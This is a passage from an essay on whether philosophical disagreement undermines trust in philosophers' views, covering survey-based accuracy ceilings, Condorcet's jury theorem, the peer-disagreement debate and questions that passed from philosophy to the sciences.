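Some philosophers think the rival theories are compatible. In normative ethics, 15 percent endorsed more than one theory, and Bourget and Chalmers note that others wrote in "pluralism" as an alternative, so the 15 percent figure may understate how popular combined views are.

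If virtue ethics is true but other theories may be true as well, then everyone who endorsed it, alone or in combination, is right about it. That is 37.0 percent of respondents, or about 46 percent of those who endorsed at least one theory. The ceiling rises by eight points but stays below half.

If the truth is a particular mixture, such as a duty to bring about good outcomes within limits set by rights, then people who endorsed only deontology or only consequentialism are each partly right. Counting them as simply wrong is harsh, but they would still give an outsider the wrong theory.

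### Tentative views

Both arguments treat a philosopher who leans towards a theory as believing it. In the 2009 survey, about 63 percent of the people who favoured one of the three ethical theories only leaned towards it. Someone with a credence of 0.4 in virtue ethics and 0.3 in each of its rivals would probably tell a survey that she leans towards virtue ethics. But she thinks virtue ethics is more likely false than true, so she already has the attitude Walker recommends.

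Scoring people like her requires a measure that takes credences into account. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between a person's credence in each view and the truth (1 if the view is true, 0 if it is false). Lower scores are better.

| Attitude to three rival views | Score if her favourite is true | Score if it is false | Average if 38% have the right favourite |
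|---|---|---|---|
| Certain of one view | 0 | 2 | 1.24 |
| Leans: 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Undecided: one third each | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

If philosophers split on a question were certain of their theories, they would be far less accurate on average than if they were undecided. If they only leaned toward their theories, they would be about as accurate as the undecided. Disagreement is therefore strong evidence against the accuracy of confident philosophers, but almost no evidence against that of tentative ones. Defending the leaners this way means conceding that they know hardly more about the answer than someone with no opinion.

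Elizabeth Jackson offers a different defence in *How Low Can You Go?*, arguing that philosophers should believe their favourite theories while giving them middling to low credence. If philosophers can believe a theory without thinking it more likely true than not, then a score that penalises false beliefs as failed predictions measures the wrong thing. Jackson's view may well protect philosophers from a charge of irrationality, but it doesn't help Brennan's agnostic, who learns little from someone with a credence of 0.4.

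### Averages and individuals

The ceilings limit a group's average accuracy but don't directly limit any one member's. Suppose that a tenth of moral philosophers are right 80 percent of the time on three-way questions and the other nine tenths do no better than guessing. Their average accuracy is 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 33, or about 38 percent, which is the most that the split in normative ethics allows. A profession that divides as this one does could therefore include a small group of real experts, but an outsider couldn't identify them from the split.

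Walker's book argues that philosophers who believe their preferred views are committed to representing themselves as vastly superior to the colleagues who disagree. *Skeptical-Dogmatists—They're Just Like Us!* (2025) denies this. The denial is plausible for a single question, since a student who gets one exam answer right need not be cleverer than the students who got it wrong. It is harder to accept for a long list. If the average philosopher is right about 40 percent of the time on thirty disputed questions, a philosopher who is confident in all thirty of her answers does seem to be claiming to be much better than average. Whether she is entitled to claim this depends on how she should respond to disagreement from her equals.

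### Condorcet's jury theorem

Even if most philosophers are wrong, the most popular view might still be a good guide. The usual mathematical support for trusting majorities is a theorem Condorcet published in 1785. If each member of a group chooses independently between two answers and is more likely than not to be right, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

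If three voters are each independently right 60 percent of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³, or 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 0.432. The majority is therefore right about 65 percent of the time. With 11 voters the figure is 75 percent, and with 101 it is about 98 percent. Larger groups also amplify a tendency to be wrong, so if each voter is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority of 101 is right about 2 percent of the time.

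The 2020 survey contains 900 physicalists and 556 non-physicalists. If they judged independently and were equally competent, each had a probability of being right of either about 0.62 or about 0.38. Physicalism is almost certainly true in the first case and almost certainly false in the second, and we can't determine from the split which case holds.

Others have extended the theorem to more than two options, where a voter who is usually wrong can still help the group find the truth, as long as she is more likely to choose the true answer than any particular false one. If each moral philosopher had a 38 percent chance of choosing the true theory and a smaller chance of choosing each of the other two, a poll of more than a thousand of them would almost certainly put the true theory first, although most of them would be wrong. The sceptic's case therefore has a gap, because the most popular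 view could still be a good guide even though a low ceiling on accuracy shows that an individual philosopher is a poor one.

Smith argues that it probably doesn't. She largely accepts that philosophers are independent enough. If 99 people believe something only because a hundredth does, their agreement is no better evidence than one opinion, but philosophers weigh the arguments for themselves, and journals reward original work. This may be a little generous, since philosophers often share teachers and reading lists. But the theorem still holds with some dependence, which in effect makes the group smaller. If 101 philosophers amounted to 11 independent ones, each with a 0.6 chance of being right, the majority would still be right 75 percent of the time.

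She objects to the assumption about competence. Because people tend to reason in favour of what they already believe, a philosopher's chance of reaching the right answer depends largely on whether they started with it. The group's average competence is therefore probably above one half if most philosophers began with the true view and below one half if most began with a false one. Nobody can tell which without already knowing the answer. She concludes that on many questions agreement among philosophers gives no reason to think that the agreed view is true.

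She allows exceptions. Nearly everyone starts out believing in a world outside the mind, and if there is one, philosophers will be highly competent on that question. Few people have strong feelings about the rules of modal logic before they study it, so bias may affect their views on it less. But philosophers can become attached to theories as students, and she doubts that anyone can reliably list the exceptions.

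Her conclusion is too strong, because someone can lack good reason to think that competence exceeds one half without thinking it equally likely to be above or below. If you think it twice as likely that philosophers have a competence of 0.6 on some question as that they have 0.4, then a majority among 101 independent philosophers is right with a probability of about 66 percent. That is a reason to favour the majority view, though far from proof. Agreement is uninformative only for someone whose doubts are perfectly balanced between competence above and below one half. The argument does show that survey majorities cannot establish philosophers' competence, because the majorities are informative only if one already assumes something about that competence.

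Smith's argument doesn't weaken the ceilings on accuracy either. Even if agreement is a poor sign of truth, and philosophers who agree may all be wrong, philosophers who hold incompatible views can't all be right.

### Philosophers, laypeople and guessers

The ceilings also constrain Brennan's concession that philosophers may be right twice as often as other people. In normative ethics, philosophers who chose one of the three theories are right at most 38 percent of the time, at most five points better than guessing. They can be twice as accurate as laypeople only if laypeople are right no more than 19 percent of the time. On consciousness, guessing among five theories would be right 20 percent of the time and the ceiling is 42 percent, so philosophers could be twice as accurate as guessers, but only if the most popular theory is true.

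Most people in the world believe in a god, so laypeople are not guessing at random on this question. Among philosophers who took a side, 78 percent are atheists, which makes philosophers far more accurate than the public if there is no god and far less accurate if there is one. Whether philosophers are more expert than laypeople on a disputed question therefore depends on its answer, which is why a survey of philosophers can put an upper limit on their advantage but cannot establish that they have one.

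If careful reasoning is still the best method there is, Brennan's agnostic can study the arguments and adjust her credences a little without accepting any theory. If she starts with a third in each ethical theory and ends with 0.4 in one and 0.3 in each of the others, her expected Brier score improves as long as her new favourite is the true theory more than about 37 percent of the time. This condition is much easier to meet than Brennan's 50 percent. But 37 percent is just below the ceiling of 38 percent, so if she is no better at this than the philosophers who answered the survey, she will gain almost no accuracy if virtue ethics is true and lose almost none if it is false. She would risk serious error if she became sure of one theory after studying philosophy.

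## Whether disagreement between equals requires suspending judgment

Two friends who are equally good at mental arithmetic have dinner with a large group, and everyone agrees to split the bill evenly. One works out that each person owes $43, and the other gets $45. David Christensen, who devised the case, thinks neither should stay confident until they have redone the sum, and most people agree with him.

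Philosophers who disagree about free will are much like two friends who get different answers to the same sum, except that generations of philosophers have already rechecked the arguments. If conciliationists are right that people should move their beliefs substantially towards those of peers who disagree with them, it seems that many philosophers should give up their beliefs. On the steadfast view, a person may sometimes keep a belief unchanged when a peer disagrees.

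### Why the friends should doubt themselves

Suppose each friend gets sums like this right nine times in ten, that their mistakes are independent, and that when both go wrong they arrive at different wrong answers. Before comparing figures, each should be 90 percent confident. They can end up with different figures in three ways:

- The first friend is right and the second is wrong, with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.
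- The second is right and the first is wrong, also with probability 0.09.
- Both are wrong, with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

The probability that they disagree is 0.19, so once they know they disagree, each has a 47 percent chance (0.09 / 0.19) of being right. Neither should still believe their own figure.

Disagreement matters even if the friends aren't exact equals. If the second friend is right only 80 percent of the time, the first should still lower their confidence from 90 to 64 percent. The number of people who disagree also matters. In another version of the case, Christensen imagines seventeen fellow diners, all as reliable as you, who agree on a figure different from yours. Even if only two of them independently reached the same rival figure, your chance of being right would be at most 10 percent.

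Adam Elga argues against giving your own answer extra weight just because it is yours. Suppose you and a friend are equally good at arithmetic, but whenever you disagree, you think it 70 percent likely that you are right. After a hundred disagreements, you could conclude, without checking any of the answers, that you had been right about seventy times and were therefore better at arithmetic. But you would have learned nothing about who is better. Elga proposes that you instead estimate, before doing a sum, how likely you would be to be right if the two of you disagreed. If you then disagree, that estimate should be your confidence in your answer.

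Christensen adds that your reason for dismissing the other person's opinion has to be independent of the disputed reasoning. You can trust your own figure over your friend's because she has had four glasses of wine, but not because she said $45 and the answer is $43.

### Kelly's case for looking only at the arguments

Thomas Kelly, the best-known defender of the steadfast view, asks us to imagine a question that people would widely disagree about if a tyrant had not killed all the dissenters. The killings would not make the surviving view any better justified. Kelly therefore argues that actual disagreement threatens a view no more than some merely possible disagreement does. The threat from a possible disagreement depends on how good the dissenters' arguments would be, so he concludes that we should assess the arguments and ignore who believes what.

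Kelly makes the same point with Newcomb's problem. A student meets philosophers who are evenly split between taking one box and taking both. In another possible world, all the philosophers she meets favor taking one box. She has the same arguments in both worlds, and he finds it very dubious that she should believe different things about the problem.

Kelly (2006) also argues, in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, that even if opinions count as evidence, the opinions of two peers who disagree cancel out. That leaves the evidence they started with, and he concludes that you may keep your view if that evidence supports it.

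Hilary Kornblith gives the most direct reply in *Belief in the Face of Controversy*. In the restaurant case, neither friend has offered the other an argument, but the disagreement itself gives each a reason for doubt. Exchanging reasons would not obviously help, because the friends would then disagree about how good the reasons were, and they are equally good at judging that too.

Kornblith also thinks that some agreements are easier to change than others. Experts on fashion agree about how wide lapels should be, but they could easily have preferred a different width, and in a few years they will. It is hard to imagine mathematicians studying Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete and agreeing that it is mistaken, unless they were much worse at mathematics. Agreement that is this hard to change is evidence of truth, even if people in some other possible world disagree.

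Kornblith's own example is Newcomb's problem, where Kelly had noted a significant shift among philosophers towards taking both boxes. Kornblith called this an emerging consensus and strong evidence for two-boxing, but in the 2020 PhilPapers survey two-boxing led one-boxing by only about eight points. Decision theorists favour two-boxing more heavily, so Kornblith could appeal to them alone.

Kelly's cancelling argument implies that if the right figure is $43, the friend who got $43 may remain confident, since the bill supports that figure. That is hard to accept, because the friend who got $45 will think the bill supports $45, and neither can tell which of them is right. Kelly has since moved to a less extreme view, on which peers' opinions count for something but don't swamp the original evidence. This seems much more plausible, but it does little to justify philosophers' confidence in their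 views, since a great many of their peers disagree with them.

### Kornblith's argument about philosophy

Kornblith has defended externalism about justification for years. Externalists think that what justifies a belief can lie outside the believer's awareness, as when a reliable process produces the belief, and internalists deny this. Kornblith thinks that many internalists are as clever as he is, know the arguments as well and have thought about them for as long. He concludes, "very reluctantly", that he isn't justified in believing externalism or most of his other philosophical opinions.

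In the restaurant case, the friends suspend judgment for only a minute or two, until they redo the sum, find the slip and regain their confidence. But philosophers have already gone over the arguments many times, and asking a third person doesn't help when each side has plenty of supporters. So a philosopher who suspends judgment will probably do so for a long time, and on most of the questions she works on.

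Kornblith's argument for suspending judgment does not depend on philosophers being reliable. If they are as reliable as scientists but closely divided, he says, nobody should take a side. If they are unreliable, as he thinks the history of the subject suggests, then no philosopher, including oneself, has a good basis for an opinion. He exempts logic, probability and decision theory, where he thinks the record of progress is good.

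A conciliationist need not always suspend judgment when her peers disagree. She should consider how her peers as a whole divide, and she can believe a view that a large majority of them hold, such as that there is a world outside our minds. She could even lean towards compatibilism about free will, but the three-way split over what makes acts right gives her almost no reason to favor one view. Kornblith would object to relying on majorities in philosophy, since he thinks a majority view counts as evidence only in a field with a record of getting things right.

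### Elga's reply about deep disputes

Elga accepts that peers deserve equal weight but denies that this leads to general scepticism. He imagines two friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and many related moral questions. Ann trusts a friend's arithmetic because they have agreed about nearly every other sum, but she has no comparable record for Beth's moral judgement. Elga thinks that if Ann sets aside everything she and Beth dispute, as the independence condition requires, too little is left for her to count Beth as a peer about abortion, so she may keep her view.

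Kornblith answers with a third character, Zena, a homicidal sociopath who disagrees with Ann and Beth about almost every moral question. Ann can ignore Zena because, once she sets aside their disputes, no common ground is left. But Ann and Beth agree on much, including that cruelty is wrong and that promises matter, and each thinks the other decent and thoughtful. Internalists and externalists likewise agree about which positions deserve attention and what would count against them.

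Kornblith seems right that Ann has some basis for judging Beth, but it is less clear that this basis shows Beth to be her equal on the disputed questions. Their agreement that cruelty is wrong is weak evidence about who is better at judging the moral status of a foetus. Elga's reply therefore blocks one argument for suspending judgment, but it gives Ann no reason to think that she is the better judge. If she has no neutral way to rate Beth on abortion, she has none to rate herself either.

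Many disagreements also fall outside Elga's reply. As Kornblith notes, Elga allows that people who largely share an outlook should take each other's dissent seriously. Two compatibilists who disagree about what free will consists in, for example, cannot dismiss each other as Ann dismisses Beth.

### Reasons for discounting an opponent

In some cases, you can obviously ignore disagreement. Richard Fumerton's *You Can't Trust a Philosopher* (2010) gives the Monty Hall puzzle as an example. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host then opens another door with nothing behind it and offers the contestant the chance to switch. Most people insist that switching makes no difference, but it doubles the chance of winning, because the first choice is right only one time in three. Once you understand this, you don't need to worry about people who disagree, because you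 know what mistake they are making, having probably made it yourself, and you expect them to change their minds when they see it.

Fumerton thinks you can keep your view if you have good reason to believe that you have better evidence than the other person, that you have handled the shared evidence better, or that something is wrong with their thinking. If a respected colleague sincerely denied that 2 + 2 = 4, you would conclude that he had lost his mind.

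Philosophers can seldom meet any of these conditions on the big questions. Van Inwagen has suggested that he might have an insight about free will that Lewis lacked and that he couldn't put into words. That is possible, but such an insight presumably feels much the same as a mistaken conviction, and Lewis could have claimed one too. The suggestion doesn't help van Inwagen unless he has independent evidence that such feelings are more accurate in his case than in Lewis's.

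A subtler reply does not claim special insight. The blog post *Philosophical Pluralism and Modest Dogmatism* (2021) distinguishes between disagreements that we can presume come from a slip in reasoning and those that do not. The disagreement over the bill is the first kind, and many philosophical disputes may be the second. A committed consequentialist and a committed Kantian can each reason without error from different starting points. If so, an opponent's disagreement isn't a sign that you have made a mistake. Some starting points may be more rational than others, as *Unreliable Philosophy* argues, even though no neutral test identifies them. People with the right starting points would then be reliable and could have knowledge.

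This may well be true, and it explains how some philosophers could know the answers to big questions. But it doesn't help someone find out whether she is one of them, because people who start in the wrong place can say the same about themselves. The reply does change the sceptic's argument, though. If the worry is that coherent reasoning can start from the wrong place, it arises whether or not anyone actually starts there, so Kelly was partly right that the number of people on each side doesn't matter.

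One might also deny that real philosophers are peers. Nathan King, in *A Good Peer is Hard to Find*, asks how often the people who disagree with us are our peers, and how often we have reason to think so. The answer to both questions may be "not often", because two philosophers rarely have exactly the same evidence, and myside bias may lead even very able people to handle the same evidence differently. But if two philosophers are not peers, one is better placed, and you would need a reason to think it is you. As Coliva and Doulas point out, a steadfast philosopher would have to think that, on many questions, most of her opponents are worse than she is at weighing philosophical evidence. It is hard to see what she could cite in support of this, except that certain premises seem more plausible to her.

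Bryan Frances avoids the problem by considering disagreement with superiors instead of peers. In *Philosophical Renegades* (2013), he asks what happens when you keep a belief despite knowing that many people better placed than you on the question reject it. Most philosophers are in this position about something. They believe that tomatoes are red and that tables exist, but they know that some specialists on colour or material objects, who are cleverer and have thought about the subject much longer, deny these things.

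Frances's version is harder to escape, because it is much easier to know that someone is better informed than you than to know that they are exactly your equal. It has an odd result in the philosophy of religion. Most specialists there are theists, so an atheist who works in another field disagrees with most of the people she recognises as her superiors on the subject. She can appeal to the selection effect, since believers may be more likely to choose the specialism. This is the kind of independent reason Christensen asks for, but the atheist would have to say how much of the specialists' theism it explains. On most big questions, philosophers have superiors on both sides, and the case for doubt is much the same as with peers.

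### Unreliability instead of equality

Sanford Goldberg's argument concerns what he calls systematic peer disagreement. A dispute is systematic if it belongs to a wider set of disputes, at least two sides have a substantial following, and it has gone on for some time with both sides answering the other's objections. The free will debate meets all three conditions, while a disagreement over a restaurant bill meets none. Goldberg thinks that in a systematic dispute there is a serious chance that at least one side is unreliable, and, in a passage Olson quotes, he adds, "I don't know that it's not me". If you have an unanswered reason to doubt that you are reliable about something, your belief about it isn't justified, even if it is true.

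Nicolás Lo Guercio replies in *A puzzle for philosophers* that philosophers on opposite sides often use different methods. They disagree about whether intuitions are evidence, how much a thought experiment can show and whether explanatory power matters more than simplicity. Disagreement among people who use different methods doesn't show that any particular method is unreliable. That is correct, but if the methods give incompatible answers to a question, at least one of them gives a wrong answer. Philosophers also disagree about which methods are good, so the reply moves the dispute from topics such as free will to how to do philosophy.

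Fumerton is a property dualist, meaning that he thinks mental properties are not physical. Most philosophers he knows reject this view, and he admits he can't claim to have better evidence than they do. But he can argue that philosophers' widespread disagreement shows they are generally unreliable about philosophical truth, so his opponents' opinions give him little reason to change his own. Since Fumerton is also a philosopher, however, the same argument may give him reason to doubt himself.

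If two people each have only a 50 percent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, learning that they disagree shouldn't change either one's confidence. But neither should have been more than 50 percent confident to begin with. The less evidence a philosopher gets from her opponents' disagreement, the less confident she should have been in her own view, unless she has some reason to think she is more reliable than they are.

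Olson replies that evidence of unreliability is one consideration among others, and that it doesn't defeat every belief in a domain. He imagines a philosopher, Bert, who is the first to notice a problem with the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. Bert looks at a trustworthy clock that, unknown to him, stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. He forms a justified true belief about the time, but he doesn't seem to know what time it is. Nobody has yet answered Bert's argument. Olson thinks it would be strange to call Bert's conclusion unreasonable just because epistemologists disagree about many other things. Most of them later came to agree with him, and if that made their belief reasonable, it is odd to say that the first person to see the point was unreasonable.

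The example is convincing, but it covers few cases. Kornblith himself sets aside people who have found an argument that the other side has not considered. Olson accepts that when a peer answers your argument and you have nothing new to say, you should suspend judgment until you do. He thinks this applies to two leading physicists who still disagree about quantum reality after discussing everything. Most philosophers who believe in free will rely on arguments that their opponents have read and answered, so by Olson's standard they should suspend judgment too.

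Someone with a new argument also has reason for caution. Philosophers often publish arguments they think are new, and very few have settled a big question. Bert's belief seems reasonable partly because his example is simple and his claim is small. Someone with a new argument for compatibilism should remember how many earlier ones also seemed decisive to the people who thought of them.

### Permissivism

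Permissivism is the view that the same evidence can make more than one attitude to a claim rational. If it is true, an incompatibilist and a compatibilist could both be rational, even though one of them is wrong. In the 2020 survey, 70.2 percent of philosophers accepted permissivism, which makes it more popular than most views about the big questions.

Roger White has argued that permissivism makes belief look arbitrary. Suppose the evidence in a trial makes it rational to believe the defendant guilty and equally rational to believe him innocent. Then a juror who took a pill that gave her one of these beliefs at random would be just as rational as if she had studied the evidence. But nobody would think this a good way to find out whether he did it. Permissivists usually answer that people have different standards for weighing evidence, and that each person's own standards look to her like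 the best guide to the truth. A juror who takes the pill forms her belief without applying her standards.

This is a reasonable defence of a juror who has never met anyone with different standards. It is weaker once she has met many such people and can find nothing wrong with them. She can be rational in the permissivist's sense and still have no good answer to the question of whether her standards are the ones that lead to the truth. Permissivism therefore defends philosophers against a charge of irrationality, but it doesn't show that they are likely to be right.

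In *Defending Philosophy in the Face of Systematic Disagreement*, Goldberg shows that small disagreements can be reasonable even if permissivism is false and the evidence supports exactly one level of confidence. It can be very hard to tell whether that level is 0.55 or 0.45, so two careful people could easily end up on opposite sides of 0.5. But if one is sure that we have free will and the other is sure that we don't, at least one has misjudged the evidence badly. Tentative disagreement, which is common in the surveys, is therefore much easier to excuse.

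### Does conciliationism defeat itself?

Philosophers disagree about conciliationism, and some of those who reject it are as able as those who accept it. So a conciliationist who follows her own rule should become less confident in it. In Syndicate's symposium on Jonathan Matheson's defence of conciliationism, the objection is that a conciliationist who meets a committed opponent should stop being a conciliationist. Lo Guercio raises the same objection to the claim that philosophers are unreliable on contested matters, since that claim is itself contested. Goldberg concedes in a footnote that his view has "an air of self-defeatingness". He suggests that this suits the Pyrrhonian sceptics, the ancient philosophers who tried to suspend judgment even about their own scepticism.

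The objection casts doubt on whether anyone is justified in relying on conciliationism, but it does not show that conciliationism is false. A rule for forming beliefs can be correct even if following it means being unsure of the rule when people disagree about it.

Partial doubt about conciliationism doesn't restore full confidence. Suppose a philosopher is 90 percent confident in compatibilism on the arguments alone, and conciliationism would lower that to 50 percent. If she thinks conciliationism and the steadfast view are equally likely, a natural compromise is to average the two recommendations, which gives 70 percent. To stay at 90 percent, she would have to be sure that conciliationism is false, and some of her peers disagree with her about that too.

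Elga thinks conciliationists can exempt their own rule from conciliation. He compares the rule to a magazine that reviews both consumer products and consumer magazines. If it recommended a rival's ratings over its own, readers couldn't follow its advice, since it would tell them to buy one toaster and also to follow a rival that recommends another. Likewise, no fundamental rule for forming beliefs can coherently recommend a competing rule. So exempting conciliationism isn't arbitrary, because every fundamental rule needs the same exemption.

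This exemption is principled, but the steadfast view is entitled to it too, so the argument gives no reason to prefer conciliationism. It shows only that someone who already accepts conciliationism can keep accepting it without contradiction.

A broader exemption would cover all the basic principles of epistemology. Thomas Grundmann's *Why Disagreement-Based Skepticism cannot Escape the Challenge of Self-Defeat* (2019) considers a sceptic who thinks most philosophical beliefs are unjustified but exempts beliefs in these principles. As the title indicates, Grundmann doesn't think the exemption saves the sceptic from self-defeat. It looks hard to justify, because epistemologists disagree about basic principles too, including whether a justified belief has to come from a reliable method.

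The sceptic's best response is to avoid relying on a theory of how peers should respond to each other. Brennan's outsider doesn't need one, since she is only asking whether studying philosophy is likely to give her true answers. Peter Seipel, in *Philosophy, Famine Relief, and the Sceptical Challenge from Disagreement*, adds that even if it is ad hoc for Brennan to exempt his own premises, pointing this out is only a very weak defence of philosophy. If philosophy could be trusted only when it was used to criticise philosophy, it would still not be worth studying for its answers. Self-defeat is therefore a serious problem for someone who claims to have shown that philosophers must suspend judgment, but a much smaller one for someone deciding whether to consult them.

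### Philosophy without belief

If philosophers should suspend judgment, it is unclear what they are doing when they write papers. In *Philosophy Without Belief*, Zach Barnett describes a dilemma in which philosophers are irrational if they believe their controversial views and seem insincere if they defend them without believing them.

Goldberg answers that a philosopher can hold a view without believing it, by regarding it as defensible. Typically, she thinks the view is more likely true than false but not likely enough to believe outright, and she is committed to answering objections to it. Goldberg thinks sincerity requires only the attitude that listeners are entitled to expect. If you ask a stranger where the Empire State Building is, you expect him to know. But when a philosopher tells her colleagues that we have free will, they know how contested the question is and expect her only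 to have a good case and be able to defend it. She would be insincere if she didn't regard the view as defensible.

Barnett thinks this asks too much, because a philosopher can keep her view while a consensus forms against it. Suppose a one-boxer learns that nearly all decision theorists take both boxes. Considering everything, she might now think one-boxing only 20 percent likely to be right, even though the arguments still seem to her to favour it. Goldberg allows in a footnote that someone might reasonably defend a long shot. Barnett proposes that philosophers reach their views by insulated reasoning, in which they set aside what other people think and judge by the remaining evidence. Theodore Everett (2015) makes a similar distinction in *Peer Disagreement and Two Principles of Rational Belief*. In one sense you should believe whatever is most probable given all your evidence, including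 other people's opinions, and in another you should go by the arguments alone.

Insulated reasoning helps keep philosophers' judgments independent as well as sincere. A majority is better evidence when its members judge independently, and surveys become less informative when philosophers adjust their views to match their colleagues'. A conciliationist should therefore want her colleagues to report what they think before they conciliate, so that she can average their views herself.

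Alexandra Plakias goes further and argues in *Publishing without Belief* (2019) that there is nothing wrong with publishing philosophical work one doesn't believe. This seems right as long as readers judge the argument for themselves, but philosophers may not always be able to do that. The abstract of *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026), a paper for the Aristotelian Society, points out that philosophers now specialise and divide their work much as scientists do, while many of them remain sceptical about settling philosophical questions by expert testimony. An ethicist whose argument depends on a result in metaphysics may not have time to check it. If the metaphysician thought the result was defensible but didn't believe it, the ethicist's argument may rest on a claim that nobody believes.

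Other proposals replace belief with a different attitude. Helen Beebee holds that philosophers should accept their views as working commitments, with the aim of finding positions that withstand examination. In *Philosophical (and Scientific) Progress*, Coliva and Doulas use the idea of hinges, assumptions that people take for granted in order to justify other beliefs. They treat "there are physical objects" and "God exists" as possible hinges. On their account, evidence can't settle a dispute between people with different hinges, but people who share hinges can rationally resolve narrower disputes and gain knowledge.

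On this view, philosophers can still know a good deal, but much of what the sceptic says about the big questions is right. If theism and realism are hinges, a philosopher can't know that either is true. And it isn't obvious which claims are hinges. Philosophers argue about God's existence and sometimes change their minds as a result, which suggests that at least some of them treat theism as an ordinary belief.

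Goldberg's account of sincerity depends on listeners knowing that the speaker is only defending a view. Other philosophers know this, but a hospital committee that asks a moral philosopher whether it may withdraw treatment probably doesn't, and may treat her answer like a doctor's statement about a drug. By Goldberg's standard, if she holds her answer only as a defensible view, she should say so and tell the committee how many of her colleagues would have answered differently.

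## Philosophical questions that were settled or passed to the sciences

Philosophers can disagree about free will and still trust their methods if those methods have settled other questions. Eleven years of survey data is not enough to show whether they have, but the historical record is much longer. Defenders of philosophy point to results in that record that nearly all philosophers came to accept, and they also count questions that new sciences took over as successes.

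### Hilbert's problems and Russell's

In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert listed 23 unsolved problems for the coming century. In 1912 Bertrand Russell published *The Problems of Philosophy*, a short introduction to the subject. In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, Chalmers compares progress on the two sets of problems. Mathematicians have clearly solved about ten of Hilbert's problems and partly solved seven more. None of Russell's problems has led to universal agreement, and almost none has come close.

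The count for mathematics is rough. Chalmers told The Philosophers' Magazine that more than half of Hilbert's problems are solved, but a count of ten out of 23 is only 43 percent. Some of the problems are hard to score. Hilbert's first problem is whether any infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor refute that no such set exists. Mathematicians accept that result, but philosophers still argue about whether the claim has a truth value. In the 2020 survey, 37.7 percent of respondents thought that it is either true or false, and 28.7 percent thought that it is neither.

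Even so, philosophers remain much more divided over Russell's problems. Russell asked, for example, whether qualities such as whiteness exist in addition to the white things that have them. Philosophers surveyed in 2020 were split among five theories of properties, none with more than 21 percent support. Russell held that a belief is true if it corresponds to a fact, and 51.4 percent agreed with him. His belief in a world outside our minds has come closest to a consensus.

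Hilbert and Russell chose their problems for different purposes, which accounts for some of the contrast. Hilbert wanted problems for researchers to work on, and he told mathematicians in Paris that a good problem should be hard enough to entice them but not completely out of reach. His list then attracted talented people, since anyone who solved one of the problems became famous. Russell was writing for beginners, and most of his problems had already gone unsolved for centuries. More problems should be solved from a list of promising ones than from a list of notoriously difficult ones, even if the two fields are equally good at solving problems.

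This objection is weaker than it looks. Russell explains in his preface that he mostly kept to problems on which he thought he could say something positive and constructive, so he too left out some of the least promising. And mathematicians have also answered very old questions. Greek geometers wanted to know whether one can construct a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a ruler and compass. Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882 that one cannot. (Whether there is an odd number that equals the sum of its smaller divisors is another ancient question, and mathematicians have not settled that one.)

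The comparison is good evidence that mathematicians can settle disputes by proof and that philosophers had nothing as effective for the problems in Russell's book. It does not measure how far philosophy lags behind other fields. One man chose each list, and others in his field might have chosen differently. Mathematics is also an extreme case. Chalmers expects a similar pattern in physics, chemistry and biology, but he gives no list of old problems for any of them.

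### The spin-off reply

In the last chapter of *The Problems of Philosophy*, Russell explained philosophers' poor record of settling questions by arguing that as soon as definite knowledge about a subject becomes possible, the subject "ceases to be called philosophy, and becomes a separate science". His examples were astronomy and psychology. Defenders of philosophy now add physics, logic, economics and linguistics.

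History gives some support to the idea that questions pass from philosophy to the sciences. Newton called his book on motion and gravity *Mathematical Principles of Natural Philosophy*. Adam Smith was a professor of moral philosophy before he wrote *The Wealth of Nations*. Wilhelm Wundt, who opened a famous early psychology laboratory in 1879, held a chair of philosophy. Logic was a branch of philosophy from Aristotle onwards, but mathematicians and computer scientists now do much of the work in it. In linguistics, the philosopher Richard Montague applied the methods of formal logic to English sentences around 1970, and linguists built formal semantics on his approach.

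On this account, today's philosophical questions look hopeless because questions that get answered leave philosophy. Suppose philosophers faced 100 big questions in 1600, and 40 have since been answered and moved to other fields. Someone who surveys philosophers today will ask only about the remaining 60 and find none answered, even though 40 percent of the original questions have been.

The reply therefore weakens the sceptic's claim that philosophers never settle anything. Whether it is also a reason to trust philosophers today depends on who answered the 40 questions and how.

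### Matter and motion

Aristotle thought that heavier bodies fall faster in proportion to their weight, and that a moving body needs something to keep it moving. Nothing seems to push a thrown stone once it has left the hand, but Aristotle said that the air carries it along. In the sixth century John Philoponus objected that air slows a moving body down, and proposed that the thrower gives the stone a force of its own. Jean Buridan defended a similar theory in Paris in the fourteenth century. By then philosophers had been arguing about thrown stones for more than 1,600 years without agreeing.

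Galileo argued that Aristotle's claim that heavier objects fall faster leads to a contradiction. If a heavy stone falls faster than a light one, then when the two are tied together, the light stone should hold the heavy one back, and the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair weighs more than the heavy stone, so it should also fall faster. Galileo then rolled balls down slopes and found that the distance they cover grows with the square of the time.

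Descartes identified matter with extension, the property of taking up space in three dimensions. On this theory there can be no empty space, because any region of space is already matter. Descartes thought that a swirling fluid carries the planets round the sun. Newton argued in 1687 that such a whirlpool would not produce the motions astronomers observe, while a gravitational force that weakens with the square of the distance would. Experiments with air pumps had meanwhile made empty space easier to believe in. By the middle of the eighteenth century, most people who studied the subject had accepted Newton's account.

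If we go by what people called themselves, philosophers deserve credit for settling some questions that now belong to the sciences. When Galileo moved to the Medici court in 1610, he insisted on the title of philosopher as well as mathematician. Chalmers doubts that such titles matter much, since what people then called philosophy was arguably a different and broader field. He accepts that the broader field made progress.

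Galileo needed no laboratory for his argument about the two stones, which shows that a theory is false, and a philosopher today could have produced it. But to find the correct law he had to measure, and to explain the planets Newton needed mathematics and astronomers' observations. Philosophers still use arguments like Galileo's, while the other two methods mostly belong to physicists. The history of physics therefore gives only a little reassurance to an outsider who wants to know whether to trust a philosopher about free will.

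Philosophers also continued to debate part of the subject. Newton thought that space exists in its own right, and Leibniz thought that it consists only of relations between things. In 2020, 45.4 percent of respondents favoured the view descended from Leibniz's, and 27.5 percent favoured the view descended from Newton's.

### Chalmers's objections

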